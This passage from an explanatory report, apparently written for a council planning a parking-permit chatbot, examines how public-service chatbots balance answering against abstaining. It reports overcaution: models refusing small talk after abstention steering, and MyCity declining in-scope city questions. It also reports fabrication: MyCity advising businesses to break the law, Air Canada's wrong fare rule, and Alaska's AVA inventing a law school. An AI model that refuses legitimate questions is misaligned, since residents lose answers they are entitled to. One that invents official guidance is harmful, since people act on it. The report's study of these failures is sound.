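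Lim and colleagues found a similar spread when they strengthened the pattern of internal activity associated with abstention, without training the models. Abstention rose from 0–44% to 88–98% on subjective questions, ambiguous questions and questions about fast-changing facts, but it also rose from at most 14% to at least 64% on small talk. When someone asked "Hey man, what's up?", Llama replied that there was no prior conversation or context. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that ten training steps on a single unanswerable question can change when a reasoning model abstains. Both results suggest that it is easy to strengthen a model's general tendency to decline but difficult to direct it at the right questions.

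The most relevant test for the council is *DeclineCraft* (2026), which put Abstain-R1 and two other models trained to abstain into a document-based system. All three abstained correctly more often than the models they came from, but attempted fewer answerable questions. The changes were extreme in the other two models, both called Trust-Align. The smaller one's correct abstention rose from 35.7% to 89.3%, but it attempted only 43.6% of answerable questions. *DeclineCraft* concludes that this training moves models "along the trade-off rather than beyond it". These models were trained under different conditions, so training on tasks like the council's might work better.

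### The trade-off as a threshold

Most of these remedies have a setting that makes the system answer more or less often. For example, suppose the council's sufficiency check scores each question from 0 to 1, and the assistant answers only if the score reaches a cut-off. The council tests it on 100 questions, 80 answerable and 20 out of scope, and counts every answer to an out-of-scope question as an error.

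| Cut-off | Correct answers | Errors | False refusals | Correct answers lost per error removed, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 28 | 0 | – |
| 0.2 | 70 | 18 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 66 | 12 | 10 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 56 | 6 | 22 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 37 | 2 | 42 | 4.8 |

The first increase in the cut-off rejects few answerable questions because the lowest scores belong mostly to off-topic ones, such as the one about the swimming pool. At higher scores, borderline questions are mixed with answerable ones that residents have worded unusually, and the cut-off removes both.

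The refund question might score 0.7. "My lad's just got a car as well, what do we owe?" might score only 0.5, although the answer is on the page with the £150 price. With a cut-off of 0.6, the assistant would decline the question about the second car and still invent a refund fee. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 would stop the refund answer, but the assistant would then decline more than half of the questions that its pages cover.

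If the council considers one error as bad as losing one correct answer, it should stop at 0.4, because the next step loses 1.7 correct answers for each error it removes. If an error is as bad as losing three correct answers, 0.6 is best. Changing the cut-off won't make the refund question score below the one about the second car. To fix this, the council needs to either improve the check or add the missing refund rule to its pages.

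## What do tests of public-service chatbots show?

Public bodies that already run chatbots face the same trade-off as the council, and a few have published test results. Researchers at the University of Lisbon compared the assistant on Portugal's national portal with their own system. In the United Kingdom, the Open Data Institute, a non-profit research organisation, tested general-purpose chatbots on questions about government services, and the government tested its official assistant, GOV.UK Chat, with more than 10,000 people.

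### Portugal's gov.pt assistant and its rival

The assistant on gov.pt launched in January 2025. It covers the portal's more than 2,300 public services, from applying for a passport to registering a newborn, and people can use it without a login. A large technology company provides it. It uses RAG, but Branco and colleagues could find out little else about how it works. They built a rival, Evaristo, to show that a government could offer a similar service using an open model on its own computers. The agency responsible for gov.pt and its chatbot was a partner in the work.

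Evaristo uses a copy of about 2,300 pages from the portal as its knowledge base. Its best version runs on Gervásio 70B, which is Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with further training on Portuguese. Its scope gate compares the question only with page and section titles, so it may accept a question that fits a title even though the page lacks the answer, or reject one that fits no title even though the text of a page answers it.

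To test the systems, Branco and colleagues chose 125 short passages from across the portal and, for each one, wrote a question that it answers. They added 12 off-topic questions, such as a request to summarise a text, and 9 borderline ones. They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash reword all 146 questions as a person might put them, and corrected the results by hand. For example, "How to communicate an archaeological finding?" became a short story about finding old objects on a walk. The original and reworded versions together made 292 questions, of which 42 were out of scope.

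Evaristo correctly classified 36 of those 42 questions (86%) as out of scope. It also wrongly classified 6% of the in-scope questions as out of scope and did not answer them. The paper reports 252 in-scope questions, but 125 questions in two forms make 250. Either total gives about 15 false refusals.

Branco and colleagues conclude that Evaristo tends to label too many questions as out of scope, and that this protects its operator's reputation. The error rates don't really support the first point, since the gate let through 14% of the out-of-scope questions and blocked only 6% of the in-scope ones. But false refusals could be the more common error in practice, because most users ask about things the service covers. In Tlaxcala, about one query in eight concerned a service that the state doesn't provide. With that mix and Evaristo's error rates, 1,000 queries would produce about 52 false refusals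 and 18 out-of-scope questions that get past the gate.

The 86% is also rough, because the 42 questions are really 21 questions in two forms. With a sample of 21, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 95%. Branco and colleagues don't give separate results for off-topic and borderline questions. If all six mistakes were on borderline questions, which seems likely, the gate caught only 12 of those 18. They also don't report what Evaristo wrote in the six cases. It may not have fabricated an answer in all of them, because the model can still abstain after a question passes the gate if it finds no answer in the full pages.

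It is unclear how well the official gov.pt assistant handles out-of-scope questions. Branco and colleagues typed the test questions into it by hand in October 2025, but they published only its average scores. A judge model rated how closely each reply matched the expected answer, from 0 to 5. The assistant averaged 4.02 on the direct questions and 4.01 on the wordier ones, and Evaristo averaged 4.14 and 3.97. (The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, the model from which Gervásio was developed, which may have helped Evaristo.)

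These averages are a poor measure of abstention, because only 14% of the test questions are out of scope. The gov.pt assistant could have averaged 4.0 overall by scoring zero on all 42 out-of-scope questions and 4.7 on the rest, or by scoring a perfect 5 on those 42 and 3.8 on the rest.

Branco and colleagues also ran a separate test with 61 requests that a public body wouldn't want its assistant to fulfil, such as "Tell me a dirty joke" and a request to diagnose depression. The gov.pt assistant declined all 61, and Evaristo declined 60. Branco and colleagues call these requests out-of-domain too, but the test concerns improper requests rather than missing knowledge. Evaristo's gate probably helped, because a request for a dirty joke matches no page title. Without retrieval, and therefore without the gate, Gervásio 70B declined 87% of the requests.

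### General chatbots on British government services

Many people take their questions about government to an ordinary chatbot instead. Majithia and colleagues built CitizenQuery-UK to measure how good the answers are. They collected the text of 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the British government's website, and had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, write questions and answers from each page. Each question is written as if by an imagined person of a given age, education, income and region, and the wording imitates posts on public forums such as Reddit. The dataset has 22,066 question-answer pairs on subjects from childcare to immigration.

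The researchers tested seven models on 7,355 of the questions and four more from OpenAI on a sample of 500. The models were given no documents, so they answered from what they had learned in training.

To score a reply, software splits it into separate claims and does the same with the expected answer. A judge model then checks which of the reply's claims the expected answer supports. Suppose the expected answer about a parking permit contains four facts, and a chatbot's reply makes six claims, three of which are among those facts. Its precision is 3/6, or 0.5, because half its claims have support. Its recall is 3/4, or 0.75, because it covers three of the four facts. The score combines the two:

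2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6

The other three claims lower the score even if they are true. The researchers did not score replies that their detector labelled as abstentions.

The table below shows the results when the prompt contained no worked examples. The standard deviation measures how much a model's scores varied between questions, and the last column shows how many more claims the average reply made than the expected answer did.

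| Model | Abstained | Mean score | Median score | Standard deviation | Extra claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.38% | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.16% | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71% | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.00% | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.80% | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.20% | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 14.2 |
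| OpenAI o3 | 0.20% | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 14.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.22% | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 11.8 |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 0.60% | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 7.5 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.40% | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.37% | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 5.7 |

The models almost never abstained. Given how often the detector mistakes valid answers for abstentions, only Kimi K2's abstention rate is clearly above zero. When the researchers added three example answers to the prompt, the rate rose for eight of the 11 models, but it never went above 1.6%.

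Majithia and colleagues take the low abstention as a sign that the models are too reluctant to admit ignorance. The Open Data Institute says that AI isn't "brave enough" to say it doesn't know, and that no advice is better than bad advice. But every question in CitizenQuery-UK has an answer on gov.uk, so a chatbot with complete knowledge of gov.uk would be right to answer them all. Low abstention on this benchmark is therefore a fault only where the answers are wrong, and the benchmark doesn't test what the models do when gov.uk has no answer.

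Many answers do seem to have been wrong. Every model's mean score is below its median because a minority of very low scores pulls the mean down. If about 15% of ChatGPT 5.2's answers scored close to zero and the rest about 0.95, the mean would be 0.81 and the standard deviation 0.34, almost the same as the published figures. On that estimate, about 75 of its 500 answers had almost nothing in common with the expected answer, while the detector recorded one abstention. The same calculation for Claude Haiku 4.5 puts about 5% of its answers close to zero.

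A very low score doesn't prove that an answer was false. The chatbot may have given correct advice on a different part of the subject, or the expected answer, which a model also wrote, may have been wrong. The tests also limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, which could have cut off a reasoning model before it answered. The limit can't fully explain the variation in scores, because ChatGPT 4o isn't a reasoning model and its scores varied almost as much.

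The Open Data Institute gives examples of harmful answers. Llama 3.1 8B incorrectly answered that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order, which could lead a parent to pay needless legal fees. Qwen3-32B answered that a pregnant woman could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it isn't available. Qwen also gave a small charity the standard tax deadline, although a charity's legal form determines which return it has to file and when. A clarifying question about the charity's legal form would have been better than either an answer or an abstention.

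The scores may be too high. A score of 0.92, Claude's median, is possible only if the expected answer supports at least 86% of a reply's claims. But Claude's replies contained about 17 more claims than the expected answers did. If an expected answer contains 10 facts and the reply contains 27 claims, those 10 facts would have to support about 23 of the claims. This could be partly because the replies were split into smaller claims than the expected answers were. The judge, a small model with 8 billion parameters, may also have counted claims as supported when the expected answer doesn't contain them. Majithia and colleagues report that its verdicts aligned well with people's, but they don't give a rate of agreement.

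The Open Data Institute also says that accuracy dropped when researchers forced the models to be more concise. The researchers added the three example answers, after which six models made fewer claims and five of those six scored lower, by between 0.006 and 0.045. A shorter reply can lose points by leaving out facts, so the drop doesn't show that the models said more false things. The scoring may also discourage referrals. The researchers adjusted their question generator so that expected answers wouldn't defer unnecessarily to other authorities, so a chatbot gains little by sending someone to an adviser.

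All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, and some newer models abstain far more often when they have no documents, so the abstention rates in the table may be out of date. It is still unclear whether a chatbot can identify which of its answers about benefits are wrong.

### GOV.UK Chat from prototype to launch

GOV.UK Chat is meant to avoid the weaknesses of a general chatbot by answering only from the government's own guidance. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the website, built its first prototype in July 2023 and tested several versions before the launch:

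| Stage | Model | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Invited pilot, late 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 1,000 people invited |
| Web pilot on business pages, from November 2024 | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 10,136 users, 23,838 questions |
| Pilot in the GOV.UK app, October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 641 users, 2,670 questions |
| Soft launch in the app, 26 March 2026 | Claude models | More than 7,800 users and 15,000 questions by mid-May |

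GOV.UK Chat officially launched in the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026 (Government Digital Service, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). It still had the label "experimental" in August (Government Digital Service, *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app*, 2026).

*The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2024) reports a few hallucinations in the 2023 pilot, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. It adds that the team needed better ways to redirect people whose questions GOV.UK couldn't answer. The system also wrongly refused to answer some questions because some pages were too long for it to process.

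The Government Digital Service added filters and rules to the web pilot of GOV.UK Chat to help decide which questions it should answer (*We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat*, 2024). Users could ask only about business matters at that stage. The app version covers the whole range of guidance on GOV.UK, from income tax to driving licences, so a question that was off-topic in 2024 may be in scope now.

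### How GOV.UK Chat processes a question

*Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), by the Government Digital Service (GDS), describes the system. DSIT, the government department that includes GDS, gives some figures in *GOV.UK Chat*, the official record of the app pilot. Suppose a user types "I have just had a baby, how can the government help me?"

1. GDS has already prepared the knowledge base. From more than 700,000 pages, it removed the types of document likely to contain personal data or otherwise unsuitable for a chatbot, which left about 100,000. Software split these along their headings into roughly 700,000 passages.
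2. When the question arrives, the system looks for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and rejects the question if it finds any. A language model also checks for attempts to jailbreak the system, meaning to trick it into producing something it shouldn't.
3. A question router sorts the request. The model chooses from a fixed set of responses, depending on whether the user is greeting it, asking for advice or asking something that GOV.UK guidance can answer. If the question is ambiguous, the system can ask the user to clarify it.
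4. For the question about the baby, software searches for passages with a similar meaning. It then reorders them to favour current and authoritative pages.
5. The model writes an answer under instructions to use only GOV.UK guidance and to cite the pages it used. If the guidance gives only part of the answer, the model can write a partial one that points to the nearest relevant pages.
6. Another call to a language model checks the answer for prohibited content. If it passes, the user sees it with links to the source pages.

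An off-topic question should stop at step 3, but a borderline question may well get further. The safeguards in steps 2 and 6 probably won't catch it. According to the developers' documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, these safeguards look for problems such as jailbreaks, personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. An invented but polite answer about childcare would trigger none of those rules.

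The official record mentions an assessment of whether the system is likely to be able to answer a question, but doesn't explain how this works. According to the record, a language model also checks the quality of each answer. These checks could catch some unsupported claims if they compare the answer with the retrieved passages, but GDS hasn't described them in enough detail to tell whether they do.

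Otherwise, the system relies on the instructions in step 5. The user guidance, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), states that the tool "only uses GOV.UK guidance to answer questions," but the official record describes this restriction as a request to the model to ignore its training data. In the Singapore tests, GPT-4o often answered despite a similar instruction, though a newer Claude model may follow such an instruction much more reliably.

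### Accuracy and answer rate

GDS judges each new version by six criteria and tries to improve at least one without making any of the others worse:

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Groundedness | Replies strictly follow the retrieved GOV.UK content |
| Relevance and answer rate | Replies address the question, and the system handles out-of-scope questions correctly |
| Factual accuracy | GOV.UK sources confirm every fact |
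| Factual completeness | Replies include all the necessary details |
| Reliability | Performance and answers are consistent |
| Reputational safety | The system limits the risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content |

These criteria cover most of what the council would want to know, but the second combines the answer rate with the handling of out-of-scope questions, which the council would need to see separately. Under the groundedness rule, a true answer counts as a failure if it comes from what the model learned in training.

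The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90%. Subject experts and automated tools assess the answers, which count as accurate only if they meet all the standards for published content. Many of the inaccurate answers were incomplete, answering only part of the question, so the share that was false must be lower than 10%.

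GDS credits the improvement to its data scientists and to better models. It doesn't say how much came from each, or whether the 76% and the 90% were measured on comparable questions. It also says GOV.UK Chat scores higher on government questions than popular consumer assistants, but gives no figures. CitizenQuery-UK's scores can't confirm or refute this claim, because they measure how far a reply overlaps with an expected answer, not the share of answers that meet a standard.

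In the web pilot, some people received no answer because of how they phrased a question, so GDS added clarifying questions. The system answers 88% of in-scope questions. If the 90% accuracy applies to the answers given, then out of 100 in-scope questions, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get a wrong or incomplete one, and 12 get no answer. Those 12 would be mostly false refusals, though GDS doesn't say whether it counts a clarifying question or a partial answer as an answer.

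GOV.UK Chat's 12% and Evaristo's 6% don't show that Evaristo is better. Evaristo's figure covers only refusals by its scope gate, on questions that researchers wrote or edited from the portal's own pages. Real people ask messier questions, and GOV.UK Chat can also fail to answer for other reasons, such as a poor search.

*'Active listening' for chat interfaces*, by Kowalczyk, a government designer, gives an example of a false refusal. Kowalczyk reviewed 200 real exchanges with an unnamed RAG system connected to all GOV.UK content. When a user asked "What is the State Pension age?", the system replied that it didn't have that specific information and linked to a page for checking a pension forecast, even though the age is a basic fact that GOV.UK covers. Kowalczyk chose the example to show how the design could improve, so it doesn't show how common such refusals are.

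User satisfaction isn't a good substitute for these measures. It was just under 65% in the 2023 pilot and 64% in the app pilot, even though GDS found that the answers had become more accurate. The app survey had only 45 responses, too few to detect a modest change. Users may also not notice wrong answers.

### What GDS has published about out-of-scope questions

When a question is out of scope or GOV.UK has little guidance on the subject, GDS considers it better to give a partial answer that admits the limitation, or no answer, than to give misleading information. Some of these partial answers will be hedges.

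GDS hasn't published the results of applying this policy. Its posts on the pilots and the launch give no figures for how often GOV.UK Chat declines an out-of-scope question, gives a partial reply, or makes something up, and they don't separate off-topic questions from borderline ones. When a member of the House of Lords asked how effective the service was, the minister replied in March 2026 that this is assessed through structured user testing and independent evaluation, but gave no figures (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

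The share of questions that are out of scope is unknown. In the app pilot, users asked 2,670 questions and GDS reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope ones. The other 1,332 can't all be counted as out of scope, because they may include in-scope questions that GDS didn't review and would also include greetings and other small talk.

The best-documented safety result is about jailbreaks rather than questions the chatbot lacks the information to answer. GDS counted 508 jailbreak attempts across the web and app pilots and reports that its safeguards stopped all of them.

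The Government Digital Service (GDS) reports that some users wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal information. GOV.UK Chat has no access to this information, so it can't tell people what has happened to their applications. GDS plans to hand these users over to a department's support staff. It has also been experimenting with passing them to a department's AI agent, according to its *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025).

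Kowalczyk's review shows why it matters where a chatbot sends users when it can't answer. Someone asked for the latest accounts of a local Scout group. The system said it couldn't answer directly and suggested searching GOV.UK or making a freedom of information request, which were unlikely to get the user the accounts. Kowalczyk's improved version also declines to give the accounts, but it points to the public charity register, where anyone can look up a charity's income and spending, so the user would probably find what they wanted.

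The Government Digital Service (GDS) relies partly on users to catch wrong answers by checking the links. But its *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that in early research, some people thought answers couldn't be inaccurate because the information came from GOV.UK, and others were sure they would spot any mistake. After GDS redesigned its warnings, just under 80% of research participants understood that the tool could be wrong. The app now gives the warning on one of three introductory screens.

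The links should help most when an answer misstates the content of the page it cites. They should help less with borderline questions, where a link may lead to a real page on a related subject, as happened with the Nigerian climate project in the United Nations audit.

Outside researchers could fill some of these gaps by testing the app themselves, but they can't repeat GDS's own tests. GDS has published its testing software, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, which runs test questions through individual parts of the system and compares the results with the expected ones. But the questions and ideal answers were not public when DSIT released its record in October 2025.

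## What should a public body decide before and after it launches such a service?

Before launching its parking assistant, the council should decide who bears the loss when a resident acts on a wrong answer. The best-known ruling on this question concerns an airline.

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the reduction after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, where the policy excluded claims made after travel. Moffatt booked two flights at full price and then applied for the reduction, but the airline refused.

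In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had been negligent, that relying on the statement was reasonable, and that this caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The tribunal held that a chatbot is just part of a company's website, and that the company is responsible for everything on the site. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

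A council can't assume that the same law applies to it. Business Law Today notes that the Moffatt decision did not come from a court. The tribunal also based the duty of care on a commercial relationship, which a council giving free guidance may not have with its residents. But the tribunal's reasoning about websites would apply equally to a public body's site, and a resident who loses money is harmed even if the law offers no remedy. The council should decide in advance whether it will honour a wrong answer, who will investigate complaints, and how long it will keep transcripts. Residents may need those transcripts because many won't think to take a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, as Moffatt did.

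### What went wrong in New York and Alaska

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners follow the city's rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI services, and the City of New York (2023) promised trusted information from more than 2,000 web pages. The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot*, first published in March 2024, showed that many of its answers were wrong. Ten Markup staff members separately asked whether landlords had to accept housing vouchers, which help tenants pay rent, and all got the same wrong answer. Days later, *New York City’s AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* (Offenhartz, 2024) reported further errors.

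Alaska's court system built a narrower assistant, the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), which covers only probate, the legal process of passing on a dead person's property. According to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026), the project was planned for three months but took more than fifteen, and the team had trouble with hallucinations whichever model it used. The one published example of a hallucination comes from testing before the launch.

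| Service | Question | Answer | Correct answer | Likely kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | Can I get a bereavement fare? | Yes, even after travelling | Not after travelling | In scope: the airline's own page gave the rule |
| MyCity | Must landlords accept tenants on rental assistance? | No | Yes, with minor exceptions | In scope: the city's website gave the rule |
| MyCity | Can a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, since November 2020 | In scope: the city's published policies gave the rule |
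| MyCity | What is the minimum wage? | $15 an hour | $16 an hour | In scope, perhaps from an out-of-date page |
| MyCity | Can a funeral business conceal its prices? | Yes | No | Possibly an out-of-scope fabrication, because the rule is federal |
| MyCity | Can a restaurant serve cheese that a rat has bitten? | Yes, after assessing the damage and telling customers | No | Probably an out-of-scope fabrication |
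| AVA, in testing | Where do I get legal help? | Try the alumni network of Alaska's law school | Alaska has no law school | Fabrication, but the question may have been in scope |

Quartz found the rule on rental assistance on the city's website, and Entrepreneur reported the wrong minimum wage and quoted the rule on cash. But the chatbot's knowledge base was the city's guidance for businesses, and the rental assistance rule may have been on a different city site. If so, the question about rental assistance was borderline and the answer was a fabrication. The reports don't include the passages the chatbot retrieved, so the last column is a best guess.

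The remedy depended on whether the rule was missing from the chatbot's source pages. If it was, the city needed to add a page or make the chatbot abstain. If not, the city needed to fix the search or the model.

The city first responded with stronger warnings. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It’s Encouraging Illegal Behavior* (2024) reports that the page now told users not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. But when a reporter asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it said yes. The city also corrected some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer.

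By 2025, the chatbot was also refusing questions that it should have answered. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* (2025) found that it had declined questions about rubbish collection, business licences and cash assistance. Its standard reply was that its knowledge was "limited to New York City government topics", although these questions were about such topics. It gave no useful answer to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but gave a detailed one when the auditors changed the end to "5 year old kid".

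The audit also shows that the same records can support opposite conclusions. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 and rated only 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported 71% negative feedback, while the city's technology office reported about 2% because it divided by all the questions. Neither figure measures accuracy, since people who rate an answer may be unusually annoyed and people who don't may have missed an error. The office also claimed more than 95% accuracy, but the auditors counted every question asked and calculated 84.8% to 92.7% for August.

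In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). A city law required a new office to assess agencies' algorithms and handle complaints about them. That office was due by June 2026, but City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) found no sign of it in July.

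Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers, confirms that Alaska released AVA in January 2026. The Alaska Court System was still offering it in May. Its leaders originally wanted AVA to match the court staff who help people by phone, but they gave up that goal because its answers were sometimes inaccurate or incomplete.

### How confident should the assistant be before it answers?

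Officials responsible for the two services differed in how much error they would accept. New York's mayor at the time, Eric Adams, defended releasing the chatbot and fixing problems as users found them. Stacey Marz, who administers Alaska's courts, said that AVA had to be 100% accurate. A council can choose a position between these by making rough numerical estimates of the consequences.

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point to a resident, a wrong one costs 9, and a refusal costs 1 because the resident has to look elsewhere. If the assistant's answer has probability p of being right, the expected value of answering is

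p × 1 − (1 − p) × 9 = 10p − 9

A refusal scores −1, so answering is better when 10p − 9 is greater than −1, that is, when p is above 0.8. If a refusal scored 0, the threshold would be 0.9. Counting the resident's wasted time therefore makes it reasonable to answer somewhat more often.

More generally, if a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs w and a refusal costs r, the assistant should answer when

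p > (w − r) / (1 + w)

The costs differ between questions, even within one service:

| Question | Cost of a wrong answer | Cost of a refusal | Answer when confidence is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| An office's opening hours | 2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| A benefit deadline, with nobody else to ask | 49 | 5 | 88% |
| A benefit deadline, with a reply from staff the same day | 49 | 0.5 | 97% |

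A wrong answer about opening hours may lead to a wasted bus journey, while a wrong deadline can cost someone months of income. Refusing to give a deadline can also do harm if the user then misses it, so the confidence required to answer should be lower when nobody else can help. A council with a good enquiry desk can therefore make its assistant more cautious.

These numbers are invented, and real ones would be open to dispute. The main reason to set them is that the council then has to state its priorities before a supplier chooses a cut-off for it. The formula also requires a realistic estimate of p. A model's own confidence is a poor guide to whether a question has an answer, as Wagner found, so the council should estimate p from test results for similar questions rather than from overall accuracy. An assistant that is right 90% of the time overall may be right on 98% of questions about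 prices and 50% of those about refunds. With a threshold of 80%, it should answer only the questions about prices.

In the Singapore tests, 23% to 33% of GPT-4o's answers were acceptable when the entry needed to answer the question was missing. Both rates are below every threshold in the table, including the one for opening hours.

### When a refused resident asks another chatbot

If the service refuses a question, the resident may still get a wrong answer by asking a general chatbot. The general chatbots tested on British government questions almost never abstained.

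Suppose every resident the assistant refuses does this, and the general chatbot is right with probability q. A refusal is then worth 10q − 9 and an answer 10p − 9. Answering is better whenever p is greater than q, however bad a wrong answer is. If the general chatbot would be right 70% of the time, the parking assistant should answer when it is 75% sure, even though it would decline under the 80% rule.

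This is a good argument against refusing questions that the council's pages cover, because the assistant should answer those better than a chatbot without the pages. It is a much weaker argument for guessing about refunds, because without the fee schedule the assistant, like that chatbot, can use only what its model learned in training. A general chatbot with web search might even find the schedule on the council's website.

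The argument also depends on the assumption that a wrong answer does equal harm wherever it comes from. Jevin West of the University of Washington, whom Offenhartz quotes, points out that people trust government differently. A resident might double-check a fee from ChatGPT but not one from the council, and the council would be responsible only for its own answer. That could justify a higher threshold for an official service, but refusals could still do harm by sending users to a general chatbot. The share of refused users who turn to one is unknown, and a council could find out by surveying them.

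Wrongful refusals may also affect some residents more than others. The New York City Comptroller warned that a chatbot this sensitive to wording could disadvantage people who have learning disabilities or speak English as a second language. An overall false refusal rate would not show this, so the test set should include questions worded as these residents might word them.

### What a test can promise

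Suppose the council tests its assistant on 100 out-of-scope questions and finds no fabrications. If the true rate of fabrication is f, the chance of this result is

(1 − f)^100

With f at 3%, that is 0.97^100, or about 5%. A system that fabricates answers to 3% of out-of-scope questions would therefore pass the test about one time in twenty, so at the usual 95% level the council can't rule out a rate of 3%. As a rule of thumb, the limit after n questions without a fabrication is 3/n. (The Wilson interval, which the Korean study used, gives 3.7% here because it allows for error in both directions.)

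Now suppose that residents ask 100,000 questions a year and 5% of them are out of scope. That makes 5,000 out-of-scope questions, and a rate of 3% would mean 150 fabrications a year. A larger test can promise more:

| Out-of-scope questions tested, with no fabrications | Highest rate compatible with the result | Fabrications a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | about 850 |
| 100 | 3% | 150 |
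| 300 | 1% | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 |

The first row is there because Alaska's team started with 91 test questions and cut them to 16 when checking the answers by hand took too long. (Court Leader's Advantage puts the final number at 15.) The team chose questions that AVA had got wrong, complicated questions, and basic ones that users were likely to ask. This is a sensible way to check that an update hasn't brought back an old fault. But a perfect score on so few questions would be weak evidence about AVA's error rate, and no test of any size could show that it was 100% accurate.

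The calculation assumes that the test questions are a random sample of what residents ask and that the judge catches every fabrication. If the test consists of trivia and residents ask about refunds, the true limit could be far higher.

The other 95,000 questions need a test too, since wrong answers to just 1% of them would add 950 errors.

### What a refusal should say

MyCity's standard refusal misled people by implying that their questions were not about city government and by giving no sign that the information existed elsewhere. A better reply to the parking question would be "The permit pages I can search don't cover refunds. There may still be a rule, and the parking office can tell you," followed by the office's phone number and opening hours. This wording avoids suggesting that the council gives no refunds, which a resident could easily infer from "I found no information about refunds."

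It is less clear whether the reply should invite the resident to rephrase. Rephrasing worked for the question about summer camps, so it can help with false refusals. But when a question really is out of scope, each new attempt is another chance for the model to fabricate an answer. If it does so 10% of the time and the attempts are independent, a resident who asks three times has a 27% chance of getting at least one fabrication. One invitation to rephrase, followed by a referral, seems a reasonable compromise.

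*Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* (Stanley and Lettie, 2024), a report from the American research organisation MITRE, suggests that software should match high-stakes questions to pre-approved replies and leave the rest to the model. The council could write one approved answer on appeal deadlines and return it word for word. This removes the risk of an invented date, but the software could still match a question about late appeals to the text on ordinary ones, which would be accurate but wouldn't answer the resident's question.

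### Handing people over to staff

A referral works only if someone is there to respond. Suppose that 5,000 of the assistant's 100,000 questions a year are out of scope, and that it declines 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It would then make 4,500 correct abstentions and 9,500 false refusals. If a quarter of these lead to a six-minute phone call, staff will spend 350 hours a year on the calls, more than two thirds of it on questions that the council's pages already answer. Improving the search may therefore be the cheapest way to free up staff time.

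Staff should also receive the conversation, with the resident's consent, so that the resident doesn't have to start again. Outside office hours, the assistant could offer to send the question on and tell the resident when to expect a reply. If the question is about a deadline and the reply might come too late, the assistant should also warn the resident not to wait for it.

### Warnings and source links

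The Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* says that AVA may make mistakes, that each answer links to the pages it relied on, and that users should check those pages. MyCity's site also told users to verify answers through its links, but The Markup found that many answers included no links.

Links to the correct rule may not protect a public body legally. In Moffatt's case, the chatbot's reply included such a link and the airline still lost. A prominent warning might make it harder for a user to show that relying on an answer was reasonable, but the decision mentions no such warning, so it doesn't settle the point. The same warning on every answer also doesn't help residents decide which ones to doubt. If they checked every answer, they would be using the assistant mainly as a search engine.

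A specific statement of scope may do more good. The Alaska courts list what AVA cannot do, such as answer questions about other states' laws or predict the outcome of a case. Such a list matters because people may expect too much from a fluent system. The Government Digital Service found that GOV.UK Chat seemed more capable to users than they had expected a government chatbot to be. The council could state on the opening screen that the assistant covers permits and prices but not refunds or individual applications. It would still need to deal with refund questions, because many people will skip that screen.

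### Learning from questions after launch

The Alaska courts keep transcripts of AVA's conversations and may ask outside organisations to audit them. The council could review its own assistant's refusals every week and sort them by cause:

- If no page has the answer, as with refunds, someone should write or load one.
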